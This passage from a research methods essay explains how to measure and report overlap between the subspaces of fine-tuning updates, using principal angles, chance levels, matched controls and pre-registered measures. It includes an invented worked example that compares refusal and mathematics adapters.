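The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines, here 64 times the mean squared cosine overlap, so both measures rank pairs in the same order. The Composition Score, an older measure, gives more weight to directions with large singular values. The projection kernel, which is unweighted, did better on average and also had the best average in two other small models. But CKA and Procrustes similarity clearly outperformed it on the value matrices, so even within one model the best measure depended on what was being compared. All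 the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the labels came from a single task. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the other measures may detect relationships that task doesn't involve.

Another approach is to train models on data with a known structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences generated by five hidden processes, each of which takes two dimensions to represent. They varied one process at a time, took the top $k$ principal components of the activations, and measured the overlap between processes for a range of $k$. Before training, the overlap was substantial at every $k$. Training lowered it markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two components, so comparing values of $k$ recovered the known dimension of the processes. Measuring the overlap only at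 $k = 10$ could have missed the separation.

No one has this kind of ground truth for safety training in a large model, which is a good reason to report more than one similarity measure.

### What to report

A report of subspace similarity should let readers check the claim and test others. Seven things would usually be enough:

1. Plot all the principal angles, so that readers can calculate any summary.
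2. Give both dimensions and the dimension of the whole space. Forced intersections and chance levels depend on them.
3. Repeat the comparison for a range of $k$.
4. Show the chance level of the chosen summary at each $k$.
5. Repeat the training on separate halves of the data and compare the two runs. This gives the ceiling.
6. Run a matched control with the same model, settings and number of steps, but unrelated data.
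7. Remove the subspace and test the model's behaviour. Compare this with removing a control subspace that captures as much energy.

Sharma and colleagues cover much of this list in their study of refusal categories.

New figures from Altaf show why the chance level is not enough without the ceiling and the control. In the small model SmolLM2-360M, the 16 strongest output directions of two updates overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 when only the random seed differed, and by 0.12 to 0.13 when the training data differed. Chance would be 0.016 for a matrix with 1,000 outputs, so even updates from unrelated data overlapped by several times the chance level. The cosines between whole updates were only 0.001 to 0.006 across the unrelated pairs Altaf tested. Altaf concludes that the overlaps between unrelated updates reflect directions that fine-tuning uses in general.

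### A worked example

In this invented example, a team trains two rank-64 adapters for the same chat model, one on refusals and one on mathematics problems. In a weight matrix with 4,096 outputs, the team compares the 10 strongest output directions of the refusal update with the 40 strongest of the mathematics update. The principal angles are 12°, 31°, 58°, 74°, 79°, 81°, 83°, 84°, 86° and 88°. As a control, the team trains a third adapter on recipes.

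| Summary | Safety and mathematics | Safety and recipes | Chance | Sentence it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 12° | 14° | 82° | Safety and mathematics training have a direction nearly in common |
| Largest angle | 88° | 88° | 87° | The safety subspace does not lie inside the mathematics subspace |
| Mean angle | 67.6° | 69.5° | 84.5° | The two subspaces are closer than random ones |
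| Mean squared cosine overlap | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.01 | About a fifth of the safety subspace lies in the mathematics subspace |
| Energy of the other update inside the safety subspace | 9% | 8% | 0.2% | Mathematics training partly changes the model along safety directions |

All five sentences are true, but the recipes column shows that safety training overlaps with recipes almost as much as with mathematics. The direction that safety and mathematics share therefore probably has little to do with either. This weakens both "safety and mathematics share a direction" and "four-fifths of the safety subspace lies outside mathematics" as possible headlines for a paper.

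We can compare this overlap with the ceiling, which is the overlap between two safety runs trained on different data. Suppose 10 directions from one safety run and 40 from the other overlap by 0.62. The overlap between safety and mathematics is then about a third of the ceiling.

None of this tells the team whether removing the safety directions would damage mathematics. The energy of 9% is a warning, but the control has nearly the same value. So the team removes the ten directions from the matrix's output and tests the model on 1,000 mathematics problems and a set of harmful requests:

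| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | 94% |
| Without the safety directions | 58% | 41% |
| Without ten control directions of equal energy | 59% | 92% |

The team can now claim that removing these directions from this matrix more than halves refusals and lowers mathematics performance about as much as removing the control directions does. The one-point difference is well within sampling error. The smallest angle of 12° would have suggested the opposite. The team can't claim that safety is confined to the ten directions, because the model still refuses 41% of harmful requests without them.

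### Fixing the measure in advance

The more measures researchers can choose from, the more likely they are to find a favourable one. With 32 layers, five values of $k$ and eight summaries, a single pair of updates yields 1,280 numbers. The field has no convention for which to report. Feucht and colleagues report the mean cosine, and *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), which compares models fine-tuned for translation, reports the median angle. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports the mean angle and describes the median, the maximum and a weighted mean as "not required". In the worked example, the median angle is 80°, which looks much closer to orthogonal than the mean of 67.6°.

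Two measures can give similar rankings overall but different rankings of the highest-scoring cases. Over all pairs of heads in GPT2-small, the projection kernel and the Composition Score had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. A researcher who looked at both measures and reported the more interesting list would therefore have a lot of freedom to choose the result.

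Researchers can limit that freedom by choosing one measure as the test before seeing the results, along with the layer, the value of $k$ and the threshold, and presenting everything else as description. Reporting fewer numbers would only hide the freedom. Nadaf fixed thresholds in advance for persona and style. The measure should still follow from the claim, because choosing a poor measure in advance doesn't make it better. In exploratory work, when nobody could have known which layer to look at, researchers can make these choices on one model and test the claim on another.
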